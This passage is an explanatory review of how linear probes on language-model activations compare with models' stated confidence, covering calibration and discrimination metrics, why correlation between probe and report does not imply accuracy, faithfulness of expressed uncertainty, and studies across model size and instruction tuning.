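# Linear Probes and Verbal Confidence in Language Models: Whether They Agree, and Why Agreement Is Not Accuracy

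## Probes, confidence reports and the measures that compare them

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Its wrong answers read much like its right ones. To try to tell them apart without looking anything up, researchers can ask the model how confident it is and record the number or phrase it gives, which is its verbal confidence, or "the report". They can also fit a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network that predicts some property of the answer, in this case whether it is right. The probe and the report frequently give different values for the same answer. Researchers study how closely the two match and what a match would mean.

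Suppose we ask a model who the third president of the United States was. It answers "James Monroe" with a stated confidence of 95%, and a probe on its internal state gives a score of 0.60 (both numbers are invented). The answer is wrong, because the third president was Thomas Jefferson. Comparing the stated confidence with the probe score measures *agreement*, or how closely the report follows the probe, regardless of the right answer. Comparing the stated confidence with whether the answer is correct measures the *accuracy* of the report. Comparing the probe score with whether the answer is correct measures the *validity* of the probe, or whether it predicts correctness at all.

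On this question the report is badly off, and it is 35 points higher than the probe's score of 0.60. The probe is harder to judge, because answers that score 0.60 should be wrong four times in ten. One question is too little evidence, so experimenters run hundreds or thousands. Measuring agreement doesn't involve checking whether the answers are correct, so a close match between probe and report doesn't show that either is accurate.

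### Two early proposals

Much of this work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, in which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked whether Anthropic's models could predict their own correctness. They used two scores. For P(True), they showed the model a question and an answer it had given earlier, offered the options "True" and "False", and recorded the probability the model assigned to "True". For P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", they added an extra output to the network and trained it to predict, from the question alone, how often the model would answer correctly. The largest model gave a P(IK) of 18% to a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho hall before the question raised the score to 78%.

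P(IK) is similar to a linear probe, but the team retrained the whole network along with the new output, whereas a probe leaves the network unchanged. The team also considered having the model state its P(IK) in words, as a percentage. They dropped that version when early trials showed no major gains, but thought it worth returning to.

Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, proposed checking what a model says about itself against what researchers can measure inside it. They wanted to know whether AI systems have states such as pain or desire, and they discussed confidence mainly as a source of training questions. A model could practise on questions about itself with known answers, such as how well it does on some topic, before anyone asked it about states like pain. The proposed check follows neuroscience, where researchers compare a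 brain measure of pain with the patient's report. Both the internal measure and the report could be spurious, they wrote, but each is more credible when the two agree. They expected early results to be mostly negative, with researchers finding internal features that track a report but also undermine it, for instance by showing that it imitates science fiction. Confidence is far easier to check than pain in one respect, because the model's answers can be scored against an answer key and the argument doesn't have to rest on agreement alone.

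### What a probe reads

A model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a few dozen layers, each of which adds something to it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for estimating a model's uncertainty, writes h for this running total, with an index for the layer. After the last layer, the model converts h into a probability for every possible next token. These vectors are the model's activations, or hidden states. Anyone with a copy of the model can save them, but companies that sell access to a closed model do not provide them. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, could therefore only ask GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence, but ran probes on five open models of 8 to 32 billion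 parameters.

The linear probe comes from image recognition. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) attached a separate linear classifier to each layer of a trained network, without letting the classifiers influence the network. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the share of images that the probes got wrong fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer probed. Deeper layers arrange the information about the image so that a weighted sum can pick it out, and a probe measures how far that arranging has gone. No layer can add information about the image, since each one works only with what the previous layer passes on.

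A probe's accuracy does not measure whether the network learned the property or uses it. Alain and Bengio also probed a small digit recogniser before any training, and its random features were enough to cut the error from 8% to 2%. The same caution applies to language models, and Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews the method's shortcomings at length. One concern is that a large probe may simply learn the task from its training examples, as *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) explains, so that a high score reflects the probe more than the activations. Researchers therefore tend to use linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations. They lose little by doing so, since Kale also tried non-linear probes and found that the linear ones did best.

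### Fitting a correctness probe

To build a correctness probe, the experimenter first asks the model many questions and grades each answer as right (z = 1) or wrong (z = 0). The grade can depend on the matching rule. If the key has "10 cents", the answer "$0.10" is wrong under exact matching but right if any answer with the same meaning is accepted. Liang and colleagues complain that papers often compare results without stating which rule they used.

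Researchers must also choose which layer and token to probe. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) fitted probes at each layer and at several token positions, on 3,000 trivia questions. Kale probed the final token of a prompt that asks for confidence, at every eighth layer, before and after the model answered. His probes were usually best calibrated around layers 16 to 24 and often got worse towards the end of the network, whereas probes in Alain and Bengio's image models improved steadily. The token matters as much as the layer, because a probe can only predict whether the model will succeed until the answer exists, after which it can use the answer as well.

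The probe is then a single formula:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here h is the saved vector, w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ maps any sum to a number between 0 and 1. For example, if h = (2, −1), w = (0.5, 0.8) and b = 0.2, the sum is 1 − 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.4, and σ(0.4) is about 0.60. Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimize the average of −[z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)]. This average is small when p is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. It has no local minima worse than the global minimum for the search to get stuck in, which is a practical advantage of linear probes. But several thousand weights can fit chance patterns in a few thousand examples, so experimenters usually add a penalty on large weights.

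A probe should be judged on questions it was not fitted on. Kale used 1,800 examples in each subject area, fitting the probe on 60% and testing it on 40%, and balanced the set so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of it. Without such balancing, a probe that always predicts the more common outcome can score well. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into fifths, fits the probe on four and tests it on the remaining one, then repeats the process until each fifth has been used for testing.

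Testing a probe on held-out questions can show whether it has memorised its training data, but not whether it relies on shallow features of the text, because those features also appear in the test questions. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) therefore trained a separate classifier on only the words and lengths of questions and answers. This classifier was only slightly better than chance at predicting whether the model's second attempt would be right, so the probes in that paper are unlikely to rely on those features alone.

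### What the labels make of the score

Nothing in the formula mentions confidence. The labels decide what the probe predicts, and studies use quite different ones.

A label can mark one answer as right or wrong, or it can describe a question by the share of repeated answers that are right. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question, with some randomness in the choice of words, so 20 right answers gave a label of two thirds. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, sampled 50. The share carries more information than a single mark, but it can mislead when random guesses are often right. Kadavath and colleagues credit the AI researcher Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100, which random guessing gets right about three times in four.

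Other labels don't need an answer key. One is how far repeated samples of a model's answer agree in meaning, usually measured by semantic entropy, which is low when they agree. A model that makes the same mistake every time then counts as certain, and Liang and colleagues give a mathematics question on which this happens. Another label is the model's own stated confidence. A probe trained on it predicts the confidence the model will state, and how well the probe fits doesn't show whether the model's answers are right.

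Miao and Ungar fitted probes to the share of answers that were right and to the stated confidence, using the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B. On held-out questions, the probe for stated confidence accounted for up to 85% of the variance in its target, and the probe for the share right accounted for up to 55%. The two sets of weights were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model encodes how likely it is to be right and how confident it will claim to be separately. They may be right, but the angle alone does not establish this, because two probes at right angles can still give scores that rise and fall together. The covariance of the two scores across questions is w₁ᵀΣw₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the probes' weights and Σ describes how the activations spread. Perpendicular weights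 guarantee a covariance of zero only if the activations spread equally in all directions.

A probe fitted to correctness predicts whether the model will answer correctly. Calling its output the model's "internal confidence" adds an interpretation, because the probe may be picking up the topic or how hard the question is in general. Kadavath and colleagues raised this doubt about their own P(IK) and tested it with two models, A and B, of equal size but different training data. On questions that only A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463; on questions that only B got right, it was 0.408. Some of the signal is therefore specific to the model, but on these figures most of it could come from the question.

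### Asking the model

Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, separate explicit confidence, which the model puts into words, from implicit confidence, which researchers compute from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. P(True) belongs with the internal scores. Like a report, it begins with a question to the model, but researchers calculate it from the output distribution and no user would ever see it.

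The simplest prompt for a confidence report asks for a percentage. Others offer a list of phrases. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reprints one such prompt in full. The model sees the question, the answer options and its own earlier answer, and must pick one of ten labels, without explanation. The labels run from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) through "Better than even" (0.5 to 0.6) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). Researchers can then convert the label to the middle of its range, so "Highly likely" becomes 0.85. The resulting scores are coarse because they can take at most ten values.

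Researchers also choose when to ask for confidence. Kale asked before and after the model answered, and the later report was generally more accurate. The improvement was modest except in mathematics, where working through the problem evidently provides useful information. Miao and Ungar used three prompts, which asked for only an answer, only a confidence, or both. Confidence given without an answer can only concern the model's chances of answering the question correctly. Papers sometimes compare it with a probe's score for one particular answer, even though the two measure different things.

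The wording of the prompt also changes the confidence a model states. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most benchmarks nevertheless use a single template, in effect assuming that wording makes no difference. It is also unclear what the stated confidence refers to. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes experiments by Kumaran in which a model's verbal confidence was a better predictor of whether it would later stand by an answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. On that evidence, verbal confidence may express something closer to commitment to an answer than an estimate of its accuracy.

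Confidence reports also depend on the kind of model. A base model has learned only to continue text, so the experimenter has to write the request as a passage whose natural continuation is an answer or a percentage, often with a few worked examples first. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to do what users ask, and replies in the requested form far more readily. This training also seems to raise the reported confidence. In Miao and Ungar's experiments, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B reported an average confidence of 87.8% by default, while the base version's averages ranged from 19% to 52% depending on the dataset and set-up. Averages vary so much within this one paper that quoting any single figure for a model's typical confidence could mislead. When most reports are near the top of the scale, they hardly distinguish one answer from another.

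Further training also harms internal scores. Kadavath and colleagues studied a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of this training that rewards answers people prefer. The probabilities the model gave to answer options were badly out of line with how often it was right. Flattening all the probabilities by one fixed factor largely corrected this on three separate tests, so the training had distorted their scale but left much of the information in place.

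### The measures

Four invented questions, starting with the one about the third president, are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Question | Probe score | Stated confidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third US president | 0.60 | 0.95 | wrong |
| Question 2 | 0.80 | 0.99 | right |
| Question 3 | 0.40 | 0.90 | right |
| Question 4 | 0.20 | 0.60 | wrong |

Pearson correlation, written r, measures how nearly two sets of numbers lie on a straight line when plotted against each other. It runs from −1 to 1:

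r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The probe scores and stated confidences in the table have a Pearson correlation (r) of 0.89. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of values. It is exactly 1 here because the four questions are in the same order whether ranked by probe score or by stated confidence.

Both figures measure agreement, because neither is calculated from the last column. A correlation can also measure other things, so the reader has to check which two columns went into the formula. For example, Miao and Ungar's headline figure of r = 0.80 relates their probe's output to the share of answers the model got right, which makes it a measure of the probe's validity.

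AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher score than a randomly picked wrong one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The table's two right and two wrong answers make four pairs, and the right answer scores higher in three of them. AUROC is therefore 0.75 for both the probe and the report, since only the order of the scores counts. Steyvers and Peters give 0.778 for GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) observes that when the pairs come from different questions, a probe can do well just by recognising hard questions. Pairing answers to the same question prevents this.

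Calibration measures how well confidence levels match accuracy, so answers given with 75% confidence should be right 75% of the time. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), answers are sorted into bins by confidence. ECE is the average gap between each bin's mean confidence and its share of right answers, weighted by bin size. With two bins of two answers each, the stated confidences in the table average 0.75 and 0.97, while half the answers in each bin are right. The gaps are 0.25 and 0.47, so ECE is 0.36. The probe's ECE is 0.20. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers; others use bins of equal width, which can give a different ECE for the same data.

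An average can also hide large errors at some confidence levels. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examined a model that predicts future events. Predictions to which it gave a probability of 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 came true only 44% of the time. Its overall ECE was still only 0.093, because its stated probabilities below 0.5 were nearly right and lowered the average.

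A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence does not discriminate between right and wrong answers. For example, a model that gets 60% of its answers right and reports 60% confidence every time has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, so its confidence is no help in deciding which answers to trust.

The Brier score reflects both. It is the average of (p − z)², the squared distance between the confidence and the outcome, and lower is better. The probe in the table scores 0.20 and the report 0.32. Giving 50% confidence every time would score 0.25, so the report does worse than a constant guess, despite its near-perfect correlation with the probe. Real systems can also score worse than 0.25. When Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) only on trivia and then applied it to LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the P(IK) scores were uniformly low and the Brier score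 was 0.431.

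## Why agreement with a probe does not show that a report is accurate

In the table of four questions, the report correlated at 0.89 with the probe and still earned a worse Brier score than a constant guess. Even so, it is tempting to count a match with a good probe in the report's favour. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The probe's score predicts whether the model's answers are right.
2. The model's stated confidence correlates with the probe's score.
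3. So the stated confidence predicts whether the answers are right.

Probes often predict correctness, though only modestly. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work by Cacioli in which correctness probes reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8, while the models' stated confidence on the same questions was near chance. Even if a model's reports did correlate with the probe, that would not show that the reports are accurate, because both the probe's correlation with correctness and the report's correlation with the probe are imperfect. The probe misses part of what makes an answer right, and the report reflects things other than the probe score. How well the report predicts correctness depends partly on how what the probe misses relates to those other things, and the two correlations don't determine that relationship.

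People make the same mistake in other subjects. *The Transitivity Misconception of Pearson's Correlation Coefficient* (Castro Sotos, Vanhoof and colleagues, 2009) gives an example from published film data. Longer films had higher ratings (r = 0.32), and later films were longer (r = 0.51), yet later films had lower ratings (r = −0.15).

### How much the two correlations leave open

Call the correlation between report and probe a, and the correlation between probe and correctness b. To find what they imply about report and correctness, first put all three on a common scale by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Write V for the rescaled report, P for the probe score and Z for correctness. The correlation between any two of them is then just the average of their product. Next, split V and Z into a part that follows P and a part that doesn't:

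V = aP + √(1 − a²) · E

Z = bP + √(1 − b²) · F

E and F are the leftovers, also rescaled, and neither correlates with P. Now multiply the two lines and take the average. P² averages 1, the products of P with E and with F average 0, and what remains is

r(V, Z) = ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) · c

where c is the correlation between E and F. The values of a and b put no limit on c, which can be anything from −1 to 1. The report's correlation with correctness can therefore lie anywhere in the range

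ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Castro Sotos and colleagues credit this result to Langford, Schwertman and Owens (2001). If a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the correlation between the report and correctness can be anywhere from −0.39 to 0.99. The report could therefore be nearly perfect, or it could be higher, on average, for wrong answers than for right ones.

A report and correctness can both correlate positively with a probe and still correlate negatively with each other. *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (2019) explains that a correlation is the cosine of an angle. If the probe's correlation is 0.6 with the report and 0.5 with correctness, the angles are about 53° and 60°. The angle between the report and correctness can then be anywhere from about 7° to 113°, and any angle above 90° means a negative correlation.

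The third correlation, between the report and accuracy, must be positive only when the two angles add up to less than 90°. In terms of correlations, that means a² + b² > 1. If the two correlations are equal, each has to exceed 0.707. If the probe's correlation with accuracy is b = 0.5, the report's correlation with the probe has to exceed 0.87. For Miao and Ungar's probe, which has an r of 0.80, agreement above 0.60 would guarantee a positive correlation between the report and the share of right answers. The correlation with whether one particular answer is right would be lower, because a single outcome varies more than an average over 50 attempts.

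Most probes are weaker than that. If the scores for right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, and half the answers are right, an AUROC of 0.6 corresponds to a correlation with correctness of about 0.18, and an AUROC of 0.8 to a correlation of about 0.51. So b = 0.5 is near the top of the range that Cacioli found.

The guarantee is a demanding standard, so it is also reasonable to ask what correlation to expect. If the report is linked to correctness only through the probe score, c is zero and the correlation between the report and correctness is ab, or 0.30 in the example. In a comment on the LessWrong post *When is correlation transitive*, a reader recommends that estimate only when nothing else is known about the three quantities. An estimate should take into account any view we have on what causes the correlations.

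A reader of Giles's *Correlation Isn't Necessarily Transitive* (2015) gives the simplest case in which ab is badly wrong. If A and B are independent quantities that vary equally, and C is their sum, then C correlates at 0.707 with each. The product ab is therefore 0.5, but A and B don't correlate at all. Similarly, a probe's score could add up how familiar a topic is and how well the model has retrieved the specific fact. If these two are independent, the report follows only familiarity, and correctness depends only on retrieval, then the probe will correlate well with both the report and correctness, but the report won't correlate with correctness.

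*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) provides evidence on the size of c for four models. The models answered multiple-choice questions, stated their confidence, and later stood by each answer or withdrew it. The internal score was the token probability the model assigned to its chosen option, rescaled on separate questions. Its AUROC for correctness was 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence stated on a ten-label scale.

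Kumaran then removed from the stated confidence whatever it shared with the token probability. The remainder predicted correctness at close to chance, so c was near zero in these models, and the report was linked to correctness almost entirely through the token probability. But the remainder still predicted whether the model would later keep its answer. It is therefore risky to assume that c is zero elsewhere, because a model's tendency to keep its answers might be associated with right answers on one set of questions and wrong answers on another.

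The bound holds for any three quantities, but the range is narrower here because correctness takes only two values, and a report with many values can't correlate perfectly with it. Suppose that an answer is right whenever some hidden quantity is above its median, and that this quantity, the probe score and the report jointly follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the report's correlation with correctness can then be anywhere from about −0.20 to 0.80, a range that still extends well to either side of zero.

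Correlations near or below zero occur in practice. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on guessing an author's age from written answers. Stated confidence had a significant positive correlation with correctness only for Claude Fable 5, at just 0.12. The correlation was indistinguishable from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, and significantly negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is one narrow task, and probably an unusually hard one to judge, but an experimenter who checked such reports only against an internal score could not have noticed that their correlation with correctness was weak, absent or negative.

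### Perfect agreement on wrong answers

The bound concerns imperfect agreement. Perfect agreement brings its own difficulty, because the report then inherits whatever is wrong with the probe. Take ten invented questions, five on familiar subjects and five on unfamiliar ones:

| Questions | Probe score | Stated confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five familiar | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2 | 3 |
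| Five unfamiliar | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 | 2 |

The report equals the probe score on every question, so their correlation is 1. There are 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in only four of them, and 12 are ties, which count half. AUROC is therefore 10/25, or 0.40, which is worse than guessing. The familiar answers are right 40% of the time and the unfamiliar ones 60%, so reported confidence differs from accuracy by 0.5 and 0.3 respectively, and the ECE is 0.40.

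An experimenter could unintentionally train a probe that tracks familiarity. On ordinary trivia, a model usually answers correctly when the subject is familiar, so the probe will pass its held-out test. On questions that play on popular misconceptions, familiarity is a poor guide to correctness. The probe no longer predicts correctness there, whatever its earlier AUROC, and a report that also follows familiarity goes wrong on the same items. Because the two scores still agree, comparing them does not reveal the error.

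The Ruin Names task, in which a model picks which small edit to a name is humorous, may be a natural example. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included it in a comparison of 30 models. Accuracy was relatively low, but stated confidence correlated well with the probability each model gave to its answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both numbers may reflect how familiar a name looks, even when the model picks the wrong option, but they did not test this.

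Repeated sampling can fail in the same way. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked models from two families 100 trivia questions and sampled three more answers to each. One model made nine errors, and on four of them all three extra answers agreed with the mistake. The same happened on two of the other model's eight errors. These numbers are small, but a report that matched the sampling perfectly would have expressed full confidence in six wrong answers.

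### The right order on the wrong scale

A report can also agree with a good probe and still mislead. Suppose the probe score p is perfectly calibrated and averages 0.5, and the model always reports a confidence of 0.9 + 0.1p. An answer with p = 0.1 then gets a reported confidence of 0.91, and one with p = 0.9 gets 0.99. Reported confidence rises linearly with p, so the correlation is exactly 1. But the average reported confidence is 0.95, and only half the answers are right. Reported confidence is too high by 0.45 on average, and by 0.81 for the answers with p = 0.1, where a warning would be most useful.

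This shift preserves the ranking of answers, so the report has the same AUROC as the probe. Recovering p requires the formula, which a user who sees "91%" does not know. The shift also makes the differences between answers so small that rounding or noise could easily erase them.

Real models also state too much confidence, though not in such a regular pattern. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared stated confidence with accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, where the main models got between 16% and 29% right. Average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the average token probability, so each model's token probability was, on average, at least as high as its accuracy. Lowering stated confidence to match token probability would have reduced the overconfidence, probably by a lot, but would not have removed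 it.

Zhang and colleagues deal with this by computing separate figures for correlation, for the distance between the two scores, and for calibration against the right answers. In their data, instruction-tuned models had a slightly higher correlation than base models but worse calibration. The two invented cases look like this on such measures:

| Measure | Familiar and unfamiliar questions | Report of 0.9 + 0.1p |
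|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the probe | 1 | 1 |
| Average distance from the probe | 0 | 0.45 |
| AUROC of the report | 0.40 | same as the probe's |
| ECE of the report | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Measuring the distance between the probe's estimate and the model's stated confidence, as well as their correlation, reveals a shift in scale but not an error they share. To detect a shared error, the experimenter needs the correct answers to the questions.

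### What disagreement leaves open

The same bound also implies that a low correlation with the probe does not prove that the report is wrong. Suppose two scores each correlate at 0.5 with correctness. Their correlation with each other can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1 (0.25 ± 0.75), so two equally good scores can be uncorrelated or even negatively correlated.

Disagreement may even be useful, because each score may contain information the other lacks. For example, a probe might pick up how hard a question is, while the report reflects a slip the model detected while working out the answer. If we rescale the two scores as before and add them, the sum's correlation with correctness is 1/√(2 + 2d), where d is the correlation between the scores. This is 0.5 when the scores are identical, so adding them gains nothing, and it rises to 0.71 when they are uncorrelated. At d = −0.5, the lowest possible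 value here, their errors cancel completely and the sum predicts correctness perfectly.

In the trivia study by Meyer and colleagues, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other, after the team corrected mistakes in the answer key. Agreement among three further samples had AUROCs of only 0.765 and 0.790. Anyone who treated agreement among samples as the model's real confidence, and stated confidence as a poor approximation of it, would have preferred the weaker signal. A fixed mix of the two was not reliably better than stated confidence alone, so the sampling added little.

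### Faithfulness as a separate aim

So far agreement has served as evidence of accuracy, and poor evidence at that. Some researchers want it for its own sake. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, argue that a model's wording should reflect its own uncertainty. If it is equally likely to give two contradictory answers to a question, it shouldn't state one of them flatly. They measure this with a score:

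faithfulness = 1 − average of |dec(A) − conf(A)|

The average is over the claims A in a response. Decisiveness, dec(A), is the probability a reader would give to A based on the wording alone, and conf(A) is the share of newly sampled answers that don't contradict A. Suppose a model writes "I think he was born in 1961", which a reader takes to mean about 70%, and 12 of 20 new samples are consistent with 1961. The difference is 0.1, so the faithfulness is 0.9, whether or not 1961 is correct.

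The score used to compare models is averaged evenly across confidence levels, so a model that always sounds certain gets 0.5. The five models tested scored between 0.52 and 0.57 when given a plain question. Instructions to express uncertainty raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra.

If we replace conf(A) with the probe score, the ten familiar and unfamiliar questions have a faithfulness of 1, despite an AUROC of 0.40. The report of 0.9 + 0.1p has a faithfulness of only 0.55, hardly better than constant certainty. Faithfulness computed this way is a stricter measure of agreement than correlation, because the values have to match and not just their order, but it is no better as a measure of accuracy.

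The main argument for faithfulness is about honesty. Yona, Aharoni and Geva imagine a model that has absorbed falsehoods from conspiracy channels and is very confident of some false claim. A calibrated report would hedge the claim heavily and so misrepresent the model's own state. But a model that can hedge its false claims and not its true ones must contain some information that separates them, so sampling its answers, which showed only certainty, missed part of its state. The example works best if the model has no such information, in which case it couldn't produce the calibrated hedge unaided.

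Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that "faithful uncertainty" is a more feasible aim than eliminating errors. Eliminating errors requires a model's output to match the outside world, and they doubt that models can separate their true claims from their false ones well enough to do this. Faithful output only has to match the model's internal state, which the model can in principle access. Users also learn something definite from a faithful report, because "I am confident" then means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again.

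They simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence is well calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.71. If the model may only answer or decline, cutting its errors to 5% means withholding 52% of its right answers. A model that hedges can keep those answers and mark them as doubtful. The loss of right answers becomes negligible only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, which they say is far above any published method on knowledge-intensive questions. The 0.956 in Meyer and colleagues' study appears to be an exception, but it is based on nine wrong answers to fairly ordinary trivia.

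Others think that models encode which claims are true and that better probes will detect this information. If they are right, a calibrated and discriminating report is also a realistic goal, and the practical case for choosing faithfulness is weaker. Yona, Geva and Matias answer that truthfulness probes have generalised poorly to new kinds of question.

Their account does not show that faithful reports are accurate. When a model is confident and wrong, a faithful report is confident too, and they call such cases "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can fix. Faithfulness can also rise while the answers stay the same. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) train models to hedge in line with their sampled answers, using a method designed to leave the distribution of those answers unchanged. The model then expresses less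 certainty where its answers vary, but it should get as many questions wrong as before.

Measurements also show that greater faithfulness does not always come with better calibration. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) scored 16 models on ten datasets for faithfulness and for the calibration of their sampling-based confidence. They describe the link between the two as weak to moderate and say most correlations are below 0.25 in size, but in their table only half are. For the four Tulu models, faithfulness correlated at 0.30 to 0.66 with the calibration errors, so these models tended to be more faithful on datasets where their sampling-based confidence was less accurate.

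Liu and colleagues also applied three methods meant to improve calibration against the facts. Temperature scaling, which flattens or sharpens all the probabilities by one factor, changed faithfulness little. Another method gives more weight to the relevant words when it estimates uncertainty, and the third has the model set out facts and reflect on them first. These two lowered faithfulness from between 0.51 and 0.62 to between 0.10 and 0.29.

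The accuracy of a faithfulness score depends on how well it measures the model's internal state, and different measures can disagree about the same model. Suppose a model is asked several times where Barack Obama was born, and it sometimes answers "Hawaii" and sometimes "Honolulu, Hawaii". A measure that counts contradictions gives high confidence because the answers are compatible, while one that groups only answers with the same meaning gives low confidence. Liu and colleagues tried other measures in early experiments but dropped them because they aligned poorly with the models' wording. That reason is questionable in a study of how well wording and internal confidence align, because it favours measures that agree with the reports.

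Yona, Aharoni and Geva say that their framework could use a model's internal representations in place of sampling. A correctness probe would be an awkward choice for this because experimenters fit it to an answer key. For the model with the conspiracy theory, sampling would give the false claim a confidence near 1, while a good correctness probe might give it 0.2. A report of 20% would then count as faithful by the probe but not by sampling. Calling a report dishonest because it differs from a probe requires evidence that the probe measures something the model uses when it answers or states its confidence.

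## Correlation studies across model size and instruction tuning

An experimenter could test how agreement depends on size and tuning by fitting a correctness probe to the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model family at several sizes, then correlating each probe's score with stated confidence, question by question. No published study appears to have done all of this. Most researchers replace the probe with the probability a model gives to its answer, because that needs no fitting. Their results show whether stated confidence follows this probability, but not whether it follows anything else a probe might find in the activations. *Don't Ask* (2026) compares numeric reports with a probe, but the reports are ratings of affect, not of confidence in an answer.

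### Probes and reports at several sizes

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* comes closest to a correlation study across both model size and instruction tuning. It tests five Qwen2.5 models: instruction-tuned versions with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the base version of the 7-billion-parameter model. Each model answered 500 questions from each of six sets, three on facts and three on mathematics. The probe reads the last token of the prompt, before the model answers, and predicts how inconsistent the model's answers will be, not whether they will be correct. To label each question for the probe, the team sampled ten answers, computed their semantic entropy, and recorded whether it was above the median for that model and question set.

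The probe's score and the stated confidence had a Spearman correlation of 0.086 across the test questions that had both. Recalibrating both scores separately for each combination of model and question set raised the correlation to 0.83, with no change to the models or their reports.

The paper attributes the rise mostly to differences in difficulty. Recalibration turns a raw score into an estimate of how often answers with that score are right. If the score carries little information about individual questions, these estimates will all be near the model's overall accuracy on the set. If a model gets 20% of one set right and 60% of another, both recalibrated scores will then be around 0.2 for the harder set and 0.6 for the easier one. They will correlate strongly when the sets are pooled, even if they are unrelated within each set. Recalibration also uses the answer key, so 0.83 does not measure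 agreement alone.

The figure of 0.086 is a better guide to single questions, though it may be a little low because half the questions in every set count as inconsistent by construction. The raw probe score therefore can't reflect differences in difficulty between sets, while stated confidence can. Both figures pool models of different sizes, so neither shows a trend with size.

The planned comparison of the base and tuned 7B models failed because the base model, asked to choose one of five confidence labels, used almost only "CERTAIN" and "NO_IDEA". A rule fixed in advance excluded any model with fewer than three distinct values. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the base model stated no confidence when given a passage to continue, and the researchers dropped a hypothesis before registering their plan. Findings about base models therefore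 come from models and prompts that do produce usable confidence reports, often because the prompt includes worked examples with confidence scores.

*Not One Belief* also used a probe on models of more than one size, but measured the likelihood of an answer, the stated confidence and the score of a fixed probe before and after a follow-up message in a conversation. In one test, a type of message the paper calls "persist" raised the likelihood of Qwen2.5-7B's answer without raising its stated confidence on 172 of 200 trivia questions. Phi-4's stated confidence moved in the opposite direction from Qwen2.5-7B's on all four main types of message, and the 3B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5 each differed from the 7B version on one type. The signals disagreed in every model, but the pattern of disagreement did not change steadily with size.

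### Pooled and item-level correlations

The jump from 0.086 to 0.83 illustrates a general problem. When items come from several groups, such as different models or tasks, the covariance of two scores has two parts:

covariance over all items = average covariance within groups + covariance of the group means

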